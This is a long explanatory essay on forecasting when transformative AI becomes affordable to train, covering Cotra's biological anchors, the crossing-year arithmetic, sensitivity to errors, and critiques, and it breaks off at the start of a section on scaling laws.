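# Forecasting transformative AI as the year when one project can obtain the training compute it needs

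## What the forecast compares, and the arithmetic of the crossing

Compute-based forecasting is a way of estimating when transformative AI might arrive. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI whose wide use would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, and how much the best-supplied single project could put into training in each coming year. The forecaster then looks for the crossing year, which is the first year in which the supply is at least as large as the need. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

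### Training runs and how to measure them

The systems in question are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. These start out random. During training, the network attempts a task repeatedly, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each attempt so that the next goes slightly better. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's report, gives the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from cats using a million labelled photographs. Nobody has to specify the differences between the animals, but the training requires an enormous amount of arithmetic.

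A training run is the whole computation that produces one trained model. It only has to be done once, because the owner can then copy the model freely. Each use of the model, called inference, takes a little additional computation.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers on a computer chip. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. (A footnote in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the research group Epoch AI, expands "FLOP" as floating-point operations per second but uses it for an amount of compute.) *GATE* uses the NVIDIA H100 as its benchmark, a chip that cost about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to Cotra's report estimated that training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5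 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At full speed, that would take one H100 about 80 years, or a thousand of them about a month.

Forecasters have to compare quantities that differ by factors of millions or billions, so they count in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. An increase from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP is three OOM. A quantity that doubles every year grows by 0.3 OOM a year, and one that quadruples grows by 0.6. Counting in OOM turns multiplication into addition, so the whole forecast can be done by adding and dividing small numbers.

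AI also depends on data and algorithms, but the forecast uses arithmetic operations partly because they can be counted. Data and algorithms, as Epoch AI points out, have no standard unit. Ease of measurement would be a poor reason by itself, but there is also a fair amount of evidence that computation has driven results. Researchers proposed many of today's successful methods decades ago, and those methods became competitive only once somebody had the hardware to run them at scale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, collects cases from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision in which general methods of learning and search overtook specialised ones as computation grew. It also cites studies of "scaling laws", in which a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its developers add compute,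 data and parameters.

Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach one fixed score in image recognition by a factor of 44. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates compute's lead, because the 44 comes from a single benchmark. For language models, the same paper cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain a year, not far behind the growth in compute. The method projects both compute and algorithmic efficiency because a forecast based on hardware alone would miss a large part of the progress.

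None of this shows that enough compute would be sufficient for transformative AI. Karnofsky openly assumes that somebody can also set up the trial and error so that the AI gets a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which could turn out to be prohibitively hard. The method treats compute as the ingredient most likely to delay transformative AI, and estimates when it will stop being the constraint.

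### The question Cotra asked

That makes Cotra's question narrower than "when will TAI arrive?" She asked in which year the computation required to train a transformative model might "become attainable for an AI development project" (quoted by Epoch AI). A transformative model is a single trained model that would have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if many copies of it were run. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra quantified "transformative" as making the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She also told Filan that she used the date when training becomes affordable as a proxy for TAI's arrival, which could come earlier or later.

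Available compute means the most FLOP that a single AI development project could put into one training run in a given year. The definition refers to a single project because the world may own far more chips than any one organisation can gather, wire together and pay for, and chips scattered among thousands of owners are not available for one run.

Karnofsky restates the question in money, which may be the easiest way to grasp its size. At 2021 prices and with 2021 methods, training a model somewhat bigger than a human brain on the hardest tasks people do would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Actual training runs at the time cost millions, about twelve OOM less. If AI companies could one day spend a trillion dollars on a run, their larger budgets would cover about six of those twelve OOM, and cheaper computing and better algorithms would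 have to cover the rest. The crossing happens when a lab can spend as much as the training costs.

### From the running brain to the cost of training

People made forecasts of this kind long before there were large neural networks to extrapolate from. Shah and colleagues trace them back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1970 started from an estimate of about 10¹² neurons in the brain, assumed that electronic components would keep shrinking, and predicted an "intelligent machine" in 1993, give or take ten years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how much computing it takes to match the human retina, scaled that up by the volume of nerve tissue, and in 1998 expected affordable hardware to match the whole brain in the 2020s. His dates for human-level AI itself changed over time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives 2010 for the prediction he made in 1988 and 2040 for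 the one he made in 1999. Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing and named 2029 as the year a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, also arrived at a date in the late 2020s.

These forecasts compared a machine with a brain that is already running. The forecaster estimates how many operations a brain performs per second, projects the falling price of computing, and picks the year when a machine that fast will cost, say, $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra objected, when speaking to Filan, that this leaves out the cost of finding the program the brain runs. Someone with a computer fast enough to run that program still has to search for it, which in machine learning means training. So Cotra kept the brain as a yardstick for the size of the model, but priced the total computation needed to produce a mind instead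 of the speed needed to run one.

Forecasting from the training requirement instead of the brain's processing speed makes a big difference. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of a single H100, so by the old comparison, hardware that matches a brain costs about as much as a car. Her estimates of the training requirement, which she built from several comparisons with brains and evolution, include a group with medians from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. The same H100 would need more than 300 million years to perform the lowest of those.

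### The crossing formula

With constant rates of change, the date follows from four numbers. Let R be the training requirement in some base year: the FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with that year's algorithms. Let C be the available compute in the same year. Suppose that algorithmic progress lowers the requirement by *a* OOM a year, and that available compute grows by *g* OOM a year. After *t* years,

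log₁₀ R(t) = log₁₀ R − a·t

log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C + g·t

On a logarithmic chart these are two straight lines, one sloping down and one sloping up. Setting them equal gives the number of years from the base year to the crossing:

**t = log₁₀(R/C) / (a + g)**

The fraction is the gap in OOM divided by the speed at which the gap closes. That speed is the sum of the two lines' speeds because they are moving towards each other.

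Suppose the requirement is 10³³ FLOP and available compute is 10²⁵ FLOP, a gap of 8 OOM. If the requirement halves every year (a = 0.3) and available compute slightly more than triples (g = 0.5), the gap closes by 0.8 OOM a year, so it takes 8 / 0.8 = 10 years to close. By then the requirement has fallen by 3 OOM and available compute has risen by 5 OOM, so both are 10³⁰ FLOP. The inputs are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not forecasts.

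The rate *g* is the sum of the growth rates of spending and price-performance (the FLOP that one dollar buys), because available compute is the product of the two. If spending doubles every year (0.3 OOM) and price-performance improves by 0.2 OOM a year, *g* is 0.5. Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report lists three trends to project (spending, hardware prices and algorithms) alongside the compute requirement, which is by far the hardest of the four to estimate.

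### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

Suppose the forecaster has put the requirement one OOM too low. The true gap is then 9 OOM, and the crossing comes after 11.25 years instead of 10. An error of one OOM in R or C moves the date by 1/(a + g) years, which is 1.25 at these rates, however far off the crossing is. If the gap had been 16 OOM, the same mistake would have moved the crossing from 20 years away to 21.25.

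An error in a rate grows every year, whereas an error in the starting level shifts the whole line by a fixed amount. A forecaster who overstates the closing rate by 0.1 OOM a year is off by 1 OOM after ten years and 2 OOM after twenty.

| | 8 OOM gap | 16 OOM gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, with the gap closing by 0.8 OOM a year | 10 years | 20 years |
| Requirement is really 1 OOM higher | 11.25 years | 21.25 years |
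| Gap really closes by 0.7 OOM a year | 11.4 years | 22.9 years |
| Gap really closes by 0.4 OOM a year | 20 years | 40 years |

On the shorter gap, overstating the rate by an eighth causes about as large an error in the crossing date as a tenfold mistake about the requirement. On the longer gap, it causes an error more than twice as large. Lowering the rate also shifts the date more than raising it by the same amount. If the gap closes by 0.9 OOM a year instead of 0.8, the ten-year crossing comes 1.1 years early, whereas a rate of 0.7 makes it 1.4 years late, and a rate near zero delays it indefinitely.

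This partly explains how Cotra's inputs can give a usable date even though, as she told Filan, her estimates of the training requirement span about 22 orders of magnitude (OOM). The faster the gap between available and required compute closes, the fewer years that span covers. At a closing rate of 0.8 OOM a year it covers 27.5 years, and at 0.4 OOM a year it covers 55.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls models of this type fragile, on the grounds that they rest on rough estimates of biological computation and that modest changes to their parameters can move the date by decades. If the gap closes at 0.8 OOM a year, moving the date by twenty years takes an error of 16 OOM in the requirement, which is not a modest change. But if the gap is 16 OOM, halving the closing rate also moves the date by twenty years. This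 common criticism therefore seems right for long gaps and slow trends, and rather overstated for short gaps and fast ones.

 In plainer words, the warning holds for long gaps and slow trends, and much less for short gaps and fast ones.

Matthew Barnett's main objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* was that Cotra had entered her growth parameters as single values, so the final spread of dates did not reflect her uncertainty about them. He also doubted that the price of computing would keep halving every 2.5 years for the next fifty years, as she assumed. A slower decline would affect late dates more than early ones, because the shortfall grows every year. Halving every 2.5 years is a gain of 0.12 OOM a year, or 6 OOM over fifty years. If each halving took 3.5 years instead (an illustrative figure, not Barnett's), the shortfall would be only about a third of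 an OOM after ten years, but 1.7 OOM after fifty.

Constant rates are a simplification, and forecasters who expect a rate to change have to follow the two lines year by year. Suppose that in the worked example *g* drops from 0.5 to 0.1 after five years because budgets stop growing. The gap shrinks by 4 OOM in the first five years. The remaining 4 OOM close at 0.4 OOM a year, which takes ten years, so the crossing comes after fifteen years.

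### Two ways of keeping the books

In the formula, algorithmic progress lowers the compute requirement. An equivalent method is to hold the requirement fixed and let better algorithms raise the value of each FLOP. This method distinguishes physical compute, the FLOP that the hardware performs, from effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated base year. If algorithms have become a thousand times more efficient since the base year, 10³⁰ physical FLOP count as 10³³ effective FLOP, because they achieve what would have taken 10³³ FLOP with the base-year algorithms.

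The two accounts always give the same date. If S is the gain in efficiency, the condition in the first account is C ≥ R/S, and in the second it is C × S ≥ R. Multiplying both sides of the first condition by S gives the second. In the worked example, after ten years, a project has 10³⁰ physical FLOP, and the requirement has fallen from 10³³ to 10³⁰. Measured in effective FLOP, the project has 10³³, and the requirement is still 10³³.

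Published forecasts switch freely between treating algorithmic progress as a fall in the compute required and treating it as growth in effective compute. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed to train a network to a given accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months (a fall of about 0.2 to 0.4 OOM a year), and then counts the same gains as effective compute. It measures software efficiency, S, in effective FLOP per physical FLOP, so if a dollar of hardware provides H FLOP per year, one effective FLOP per year costs 1/(H × S) dollars. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* multiplies investment by price-performance to get "physical FLOP" and then adjusts the result for algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes better algorithms as having the same effect as a larger fleet of machines. *GATE* also accounts for the fact that a new algorithm makes every chip a company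 already owns more productive, while a better chip design helps only with the chips it has yet to buy.

A forecast that compares a falling requirement with effective compute mixes the accounts and counts algorithmic progress twice. In the worked example, the gap would then seem to close by 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1 OOM a year, and the crossing would seem to come after 7.3 years instead of 10. At that date, a project would have only about 1/150 of the compute it needed.

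Mismatched base years can cause the same mistake in a less obvious way. Cotra stated her requirement for the algorithms of 2020. Barnett, in *A compute based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, centred his on about 10³² FLOP with the algorithms of 2023. Anyone who compares Barnett's figure with effective compute counted from 2020 counts three years of algorithmic progress twice, once in the requirement and once in the effective compute. At 0.3 OOM a year, the error is 0.9 OOM, which would make the date in the worked example about 1.1 years too early.

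Growth figures can lead to the same error. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives annual growth of 4.5-fold for training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency, and puts growth in effective training compute at about tenfold. (The product is 13.5, and rounding it to ten adds most of a year to the time needed to close a gap of 8 OOM.) The tenfold figure already includes algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster who treats it as growth in available compute, and also lets the requirement fall threefold a year, counts algorithmic progress twice and would predict that an 8 OOM gap closes in 5.4 years, rather than the 8 years implied by the tenfold figure alone.

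Even when the accounting is consistent, S is a single number that represents many different improvements. *GATE* acknowledges that its measure of effective compute does not capture how the gains may vary with the scale of computation. An improvement that saves half the compute in a small experiment might save nine tenths of it, or nothing, in a run a million times larger. Switching between the two accounts does not correct this, because they are the same calculation written in two ways.

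## Estimating the required compute from brains and evolution

Cotra could not directly measure the compute needed to train a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. She started from the human brain, the one thing known to have the abilities in question, and made six estimates. Each is based on an anchor, a biological quantity that one can at least roughly count. For four of them, she used the brain's computing speed to set the model's, then estimated how much training such a model needs. The anchors for the other two are the computation done by a person growing up and the computation done by all animals over the course of evolution. All six estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, and she estimated separately how fast the requirement falls after that.

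### From the brain's speed to the model's size

Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had already estimated that a human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The simplest way to reach the middle of that range is to count synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on a signal about once a second, which takes roughly one FLOP. In *Biological Anchors*, a long review of the report, Scott Alexander (2022) wonders about computation inside dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its signals, but expects the range to be wide enough to cover any error from this. Cotra used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central figure.

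Cotra then assumed that a machine would need ten times as much compute as the human brain. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. Cotra also compared AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, with a honeybee. It ran on about as much compute as a honeybee's brain and seemed to her about as impressive. Alexander asks "Impressive at what?", which is hard to answer. The extra order of magnitude is a judgement, and a forecaster could defend adding zero or two.

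This gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Epoch AI explains a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model, a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Using this unit makes the estimate independent of hardware speed.

Cotra next converted speed into a number of parameters. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass, the process of turning an input into an output. She guessed that a transformative model would make between 0.1 and 10 passes a second. Synapses fire at about that rate, English speakers manage about 2.5 words a second, and the best video-game players react in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP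 per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She chose a ratio of about 30, somewhat above the middle of the range, because a higher ratio means fewer parameters, which need less data, and developers would try to economise. This gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and about three OOM more than GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.

### The formula, worked for a one-second horizon

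Cotra multiplies three things together:

**training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α**

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, about 10¹⁶ FLOP.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. It is how much experience the model needs before it gets one useful learning signal.
- P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴.
- K and α describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. Her worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

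K·P^α is the number of learning signals, or data points, that training requires. Each one takes H seconds of experience, and each second of experience uses an amount of compute F. With α at 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

Suppose the horizon is one second. Then

P^α = (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹¹

K·P^α ≈ 1,700 × 3.8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points

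F × H × K·P^α ≈ 10¹⁶ × 1 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ **6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP**

That is about two data points per parameter, and roughly 20 million years of subjective experience. At the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that Cotra considered achievable in 2020, the training would cost about $65 trillion.

She applied the same formula to a much smaller model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed 3 × 10⁹ parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second (between a bee and a mouse) and a horizon of one hour, and got 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $200 million. (The printed calculation has 10¹¹ where the parameter count should be, but her answer is right for 3 × 10⁹.) She thought nobody had built such a model because of the price.

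An error in the estimate of the brain's compute affects both the compute needed to run the model and the amount of data needed to train it. A model that performs ten times as many operations per second also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs 6.3 times as much data, and the total training compute rises 63-fold. The tenfold allowance for inefficient engineering therefore added 1.8 OOM to the requirement. Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's compute span four OOM, which produces a range of about seven OOM in training compute.

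The horizon enters only once, so the total grows in proportion to it:

| Effective horizon length | Formula with central values | Cotra's median for the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | |
| 32 seconds (middle of the short class) | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| 8.8 hours (middle of the medium class) | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 1 year (middle of the long class) | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP |

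The columns differ by a factor of about 20 for short horizons and 2 for long ones. Cotra combined wide probability distributions for the inputs, and the median of the result need not equal the product of the central values. The mismatch is small beside the other uncertainties, but a factor of 20 is 1.3 OOM, which shifts the forecast by more than a year and a half if the gap closes at 0.8 OOM a year. Summaries of the report also give different figures. Epoch AI gives 10³² and 10³⁷ for the short and long medians, and Alexander gives 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ for the three classes.

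### How long the horizon has to be

Epoch AI describes the effective horizon length (H) as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, feedback comes after one word. Alexander contrasts playing a slot machine, which gives a result within a second, with starting a company, which might take ten years to succeed or fail. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

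Her case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text, and AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, whereas a professional player trains for a few years. A transformative model would probably have to learn unfamiliar work about as quickly as people do. She doubted that researchers could write such a good learning algorithm by hand, and expected them to use meta-learning, which means training a model to learn quickly. Natural selection seems to have produced quick learners by acting on animals over whole generations, each lasting months or years. If it also takes months or years to see which of two similar models learns better, then H is months or years long.

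Developers have several ways around this. People can reward a step that looks sensible without waiting for its consequences, much as parents reward tooth-brushing. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or learn a skill on short problems and apply it to long ones. A Dota 2 match lasts about twenty minutes, but OpenAI's program beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra expected developers to get better at such shortcuts, so she considered a horizon of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

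Real training also mixes horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. If just 1% of the data points take a year each, the average is at least three and a half days, even if all the others take a second. Cotra tried a model in which a fraction q of the data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody knew q, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which raises the compute requirement by five OOM. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating each phase of training separately, since a language model first learns to predict one word at a time and only later trains on human ratings, where the horizon is arguably longer. These estimates would still be guesses, but about things a developer can observe.

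She ended up with three classes, each three OOM wide. Short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 seconds, medium ones from 1,000 seconds to about 12 days, and long ones from about 12 days to 32 years. The upper limit is slightly longer than an early human took to grow up and have children.

This quantity differs from the length of task that an AI system can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures. A model that learned from second-long signals may well carry out hour-long tasks, which is the idea behind the shortcuts. Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), argues from METR's results that the "seconds" anchor "is ruled out", because systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are working through those that take hours. But ruling out this short-horizon anchor would require training a short-horizon model with clearly more compute than the anchor calls for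 and finding that the result wasn't transformative.

### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor requires the least compute. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", for three reasons. Existing models already needed far more experience than one lifetime, about 100 lifetimes of reading in GPT-3's case. Learning over a lifetime is also more like manufacturing something than running it, and Christiano's comparison put human manufacturing three to five OOM behind nature's. Finally, evolution may give babies a head start, such as a feel for faces and for how objects move. The median came to 10²⁷ FLOP, and rose to 10²⁸ after she gave less weight to amounts of compute that developers had already used or could easily afford.

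The genome anchor again assumes 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. The reasoning is that evolution searched through short sets of instructions for growing brains rather than through all possible brains, and researchers might do the same. Each set of instructions took evolution a long time to test, so the anchor uses a long horizon, from 1 to 32 years. The formula gives a median of about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

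Alexander finds the genome anchor "even crazier" than counting evolution's computations. He notes that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours, and that much of the human genome concerns things like kidneys. Cotra was also sceptical, because such a model would perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, compared with 1 to 100 for ordinary networks, and nobody in 2020 knew how to design one. She also applied the idea to mice, whose genome is about as long as ours. If genome size set the amount of data, a mouse-like model that learned new games as fast as a person would have cost less than $3 million to train. As of 2020, researchers had tried to build such quick learners without success. She found genome size more believable as a rough guide to how many of an ordinary network's data points must have a long horizon.

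The evolution anchor adds up the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons, which appeared roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, dominate the sum. There are about 10²¹ of them at any time, and at about 10⁴ FLOP/s each they perform 10²⁵ FLOP every second. All living humans together perform slightly less, and for most of evolutionary history there were no humans. So Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode:

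10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

She made no upward adjustment here, and thought there were good arguments for a downward one.

### Six medians and their weights

| Anchor | How it sets the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's computation to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% | Models need far more examples than people; companies could nearly afford it already |
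| Short horizon | Network sized by the brain's speed, signals within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | Learning to predict what comes next may be most of the work |
| Genome | Brain's speed, genome's parameter count, signals after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | Nobody knew how to design such a model |
| Medium horizon | Network sized by the brain's speed, signals within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | Shortcuts probably trim a long horizon by two or three OOM |
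| Long horizon | Network sized by the brain's speed, signals within 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | The default if no shortcut works |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | Human methods should beat natural selection |
| None of the six | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% | Something nobody has thought of |

Each anchor's weight is Cotra's probability that the smallest workable training run needs about as much compute as that anchor implies. To set some of the weights, she first judged there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be enough, then divided that 80% among five anchors. Each anchor has a wide distribution around its median, and the final estimate is the weighted mixture of these distributions.

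The last 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's computation would not be enough with 2020 methods. For example, training might get stuck on bad solutions however long it ran. Cotra thought 25% was defensible here but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Machines had already learned to recognise objects and control limbs with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used to produce those abilities. AlphaStar's entire training took about 10²³ FLOP, which by her count equals a hundredth of a second of evolution. Evolution was also wasteful, because the food supply set the number of animals and luck often decided which survived. In her timeline calculation, the 10% counts as no transformative AI this century.

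### Whether brains and machines use compute comparably

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in a December 2021 essay. He observed that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts, because we know how differently neurons and chips use energy. He argued that since we don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will, we have no reason to expect the two amounts to match.

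In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says he would take watts seriously as a measure if they behaved the way compute does. AI would have to improve steadily as it drew more power, show insect-like abilities at about an insect's wattage, and start to succeed at vision and speech recognition as its power consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure available. He adds that scientists are more likely to match the brain's software, meaning its efficiency at turning computation into thought, than its hardware.

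This seems to me*—*

 a good answer about watts and a weaker one about brains. Steady improvement with compute shows that more of it helps, but it doesn't show that anything special happens at the brain's level. The objection does have limited reach, though. As Epoch AI notes, the three horizon anchors don't correspond to any biological process. The brain only tells them how big the model should be, and the rest comes from machine learning. A forecaster who accepts Yudkowsky's point can widen the range for F. Allowing an error of three OOM in either direction spreads the requirement for a given horizon over about 11 OOM, which is a great deal, but still narrower than knowing nothing.

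Karnofsky's other defence is that the anchors work better as limits than as best guesses, which is the theme of his essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Once a project can afford one very wasteful route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes the wasteful route works at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Alexander's 2026 review reports that the scaling laws have mostly held since then, which is evidence for Karnofsky's side. (Yudkowsky also expected new paradigms to overtake the calculation, but that bears on what the date means more than on the size of the requirement.)

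A commenter on Karnofsky's reply returned to the comparison with evolution, arguing that natural selection and human research explore possible designs along different paths, so the compute one path needs may not indicate how much the other needs. Karnofsky replied that even when two processes are very different, it can be reasonable to guess that the second will need no more than the first. That reasoning supports using 10⁴¹ as a ceiling, but it would be a poor argument for treating 10⁴¹ as a likely value, as Cotra's 10% weight does to some extent.

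### The cost of a world to evolve in

Even as a ceiling, 10⁴¹ FLOP may be too low, because it counts only the computation inside animals' nervous systems. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating the environment in which those animals evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected widely varying estimates of the compute this would take. Nuño Sempere's range starts at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would add almost nothing to 10⁴¹. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would bring the total to about 10⁶⁰. Jennifer Lin argued that a rerun would also need simulated bodies, with senses and limbs, and a space of possible brain designs to search. She expected the simulation to take a significant share of the total compute but did not quantify it.

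The reply is that simulating the environment may take little compute. The anchor already allows 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second for nervous systems, so an environment that needed the same amount would only double the total, adding 0.3 OOM. Spread over the Earth's surface, this extra compute comes to about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for every 10 m × 10 m plot, which is enough for the physics of a detailed video game. Shared among 10²¹ nematodes, however, it leaves only 10⁴ FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings, which is very little. The reply therefore holds only if intelligence can evolve in something like a game, without a realistic simulation of the soil, and nobody knows whether it can. The problem hardly arises for a model that learns from stored text, because the text already exists.

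Ahuja and Schmidt tried to avoid simulation. They started from an estimate by Ege Erdil, who had converted all the sunlight reaching the Earth into computation at the greatest efficiency physics allows and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. They replaced that efficiency with the human brain's, which gives 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or the whole body's, which gives 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both figures are close to Cotra's, but the agreement is weak evidence because converting the energy in a process, such as a rainstorm, at the brain's efficiency doesn't show how much computation it would take to simulate that process.

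Erdil also pointed out a selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved have observers who can make this estimate, so intelligence may have evolved unusually quickly on Earth. He estimated that the correction could be up to six OOM.

### Why the middle barely moves

These corrections matter to anyone who uses evolution as an upper bound, but they barely change the central estimate. The average exponent of the six medians, using Cotra's weights and leaving out the reserved 10%, is 34.6, close to the medium-horizon anchor's 34.5. Raising the evolution median from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ increases the average to 35.2.

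Changing the weights hardly affects the result either. Equal weights give 34.3. Alexander preferred to drop the genome anchor and weight the other five equally, which gives 34.5. The low-compute anchors lie about as far below the medium horizon as the high-compute ones lie above it, so any roughly balanced set of weights gives a similar result. In his 2026 review, Alexander also observes that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, and that a forecaster who kept only the anchor of hours to days would get nearly the same result. He suggests that this may be the method working as intended, or may have been luck.

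Averaging the six estimates does not cancel much of their error, because the errors are not independent. Five of the six use the same figure for the brain's speed. If that figure is ten times too low, the three horizon anchors are each too low by 1.8 OOM, and the lifetime and genome anchors by 1 OOM. The average is then too low by about 1.5 OOM with Cotra's weights, and by about 1.2 OOM with equal weights. The three horizon anchors differ only in H, and Cotra divided the range of H into equal parts, so the medium one had to fall in the middle. The evolution anchor is not fully independent either, since one of Cotra's reasons for not lowering it was that it would then have fallen below the long-horizon anchor, which struck her as strange.

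The spread of the anchors is therefore more informative than their agreement on a middle value, and it fairly reflects how little anyone knew in 2020 about what training would require. The case for a figure near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP rests mostly on the medium-horizon anchor, which depends on whether a model running at ten times the brain's speed can learn what it needs from signals that arrive within hours or days.

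## Estimating the required compute from scaling laws and measured AI performance

By 2023, forecasters had far more data on how language models improve with compute than Cotra had in 2020, and some of them stopped basing their estimates on the brain. Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing an expert cannot tell from a person's. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Both give a training requirement that a forecaster can use in the crossing formula, though for different milestones.

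### From prediction error to indistinguishable text

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

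**L = E + A·N^−α + B·D^−β**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because human writing is itself partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the excess loss, which comes from having too few parameters and too little data. Epoch AI uses A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (Hoffmann's paper has 406 for A, so 306 may be a misprint. Using 406 would slightly more than double the compute figure worked out below.)

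By the formula, matching human text exactly would take infinite compute, because the loss approaches E but never reaches it. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) worked out how close to E a model's loss has to get before its text passes for a person's.

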